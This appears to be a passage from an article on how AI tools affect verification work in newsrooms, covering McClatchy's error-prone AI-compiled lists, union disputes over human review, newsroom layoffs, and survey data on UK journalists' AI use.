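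Another error, at the Idaho Statesman, more closely resembles the problems of AI search. In June the newspaper published an AI-compiled list that said Clairvoyant Brewing Company in Boise was closing. The brewery had announced in January that it planned to close, but in February it said it would stay open. The Statesman had reported both developments correctly at the time, according to The Stranger. Co-owner Mike Edmondson says that sales have since fallen 20% to 50%, depending on the month, and that the article hurt the business.

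The tool behind the list summarises the newspaper's own articles, so it presumably used the one from January and missed the one from February. A reviewer who checked the January article would have found that it supported the sentence. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to search for later news about the brewery or phone its owners. The reporter who wrote the February article would probably have noticed the error immediately, but editors usually review these lists without showing them to the original writers.

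A list of ten businesses could need ten such searches, or half an hour's work at three minutes each. That is probably longer than an editor expects to spend on an article that an AI tool wrote in moments. A newsroom could shorten the work by having the software show the newest article about each business beside the one it summarised.

Union members at another McClatchy paper, the Tri-City Herald, reviewed dozens of these lists and found errors in many of them. One list confused a waterfront development called Point Ruston with the city of Ruston. The reviewers didn't publish an error rate, and as critics of the tool they were looking for mistakes, but their examples are specific enough for anyone to check.

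### Who does the extra work

McClatchy's journalists object that the tool creates work for people who are already busy. In March, 31 of the 35 union members at the Sacramento Bee refused to let the newspaper put their names on the tool's articles, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter and vice chair of the union, told CapRadio (2026) that editors would be "even more swamped" and that this would harm the stories journalists cared about most. Several McClatchy journalists told Keierleber that they had to check and correct the tool's output on top of their usual duties, WNIP reports.

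Nobody has published timings that would settle whether they are right, but the objection is plausible because the tool can produce text much faster than anyone can read it. If an editor makes five 480-word versions of one story, just reading them takes ten minutes.

McClatchy also has fewer people to do the reading. Earlier in 2026 it told staff that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year before, but in September it laid off more than 90 journalists. The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). An unnamed person close to the decision told The New York Times that AI wasn't the reason for the layoffs. A rule that a person must review everything provides much less protection against errors at a newspaper with one editor than at one with four.

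The unions have tried to put human review into their contracts. In negotiations with several Pacific Northwest newspapers, McClatchy crossed out a ban on publishing AI content without human editorial review and proposed limiting the ban to content that AI had "substantially" created, according to CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). The company later tentatively agreed to human review of content generated from journalists' original reporting, The Stranger reports. Neither account mentions how long a review should take, and an editor could comply by glancing at each article.

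### Does the saved time go into checking?

The Plain Dealer in Cleveland is a more encouraging example. Its reporters gather the facts and an "AI rewrite desk" drafts the stories. Leila Atassi, who oversees the experiment, told CJR that reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have gained a day for reporting in the field. She is describing her own project, but her account shows that a newsroom can choose to keep the number of stories steady. A day in the field may improve verification, since reporters can talk to people and see things that no document records.

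The Independent's chief executive, Christian Broughton, says that in-house AI tools, including a searchable 40-year archive, have made editors six times more productive. Abu-Fadel describes this as economic productivity, which does not measure how carefully editors check what they find. In Norway, the editor of the trade publication Journalisten argues for using AI to slow journalism's "hamster wheel" (*Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in Hvis KI skriver artikkelen, hva skal journalisten bruke tiden på?*).

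The broadest evidence comes from a survey of 1,004 British journalists between August and November 2024. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025) reports that 22% used AI for story research at least once a month, but only 12% used it for fact-checking, verification or assessing sources. The survey defined AI broadly, and both figures may well be higher now.

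It also asked how often journalists worked on low-level tasks, such as transcribing or cleaning data.

| AI use at work | Say they do low-level tasks too often |
|---|---|
| Daily | 59% |
| 1–4 times a week | 50% |
| 1–3 times a month | 48% |
| Less than once a month | 36% |
| Never | 37% |

Only 96 respondents used AI daily, but the gap between them and non-users is unlikely to be due to chance. Daily users were also no more satisfied with the time they had for complex and creative work. 55% thought it was about right, compared with 66% of those who never used AI.

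The researchers suggest that AI may create new low-level tasks, including checking its output. Journalists with too much tedious work may also use AI more often to get through it. Respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether the AI use or the low-level work came first, and some daily users may have had even more low-level work before they started using AI. The results are still evidence against the idea that AI had already freed its heaviest users from routine work.

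Editors may not know about some of this AI use. Story research was the fourth most common task for which journalists used AI themselves, but the eighth most common for which they had noticed others using it at their main outlet. Thurman and colleagues suggest that some journalists may be uncomfortable telling coworkers about their AI use. An editor who doesn't know that a fact came from an AI search can't set aside time to check it.
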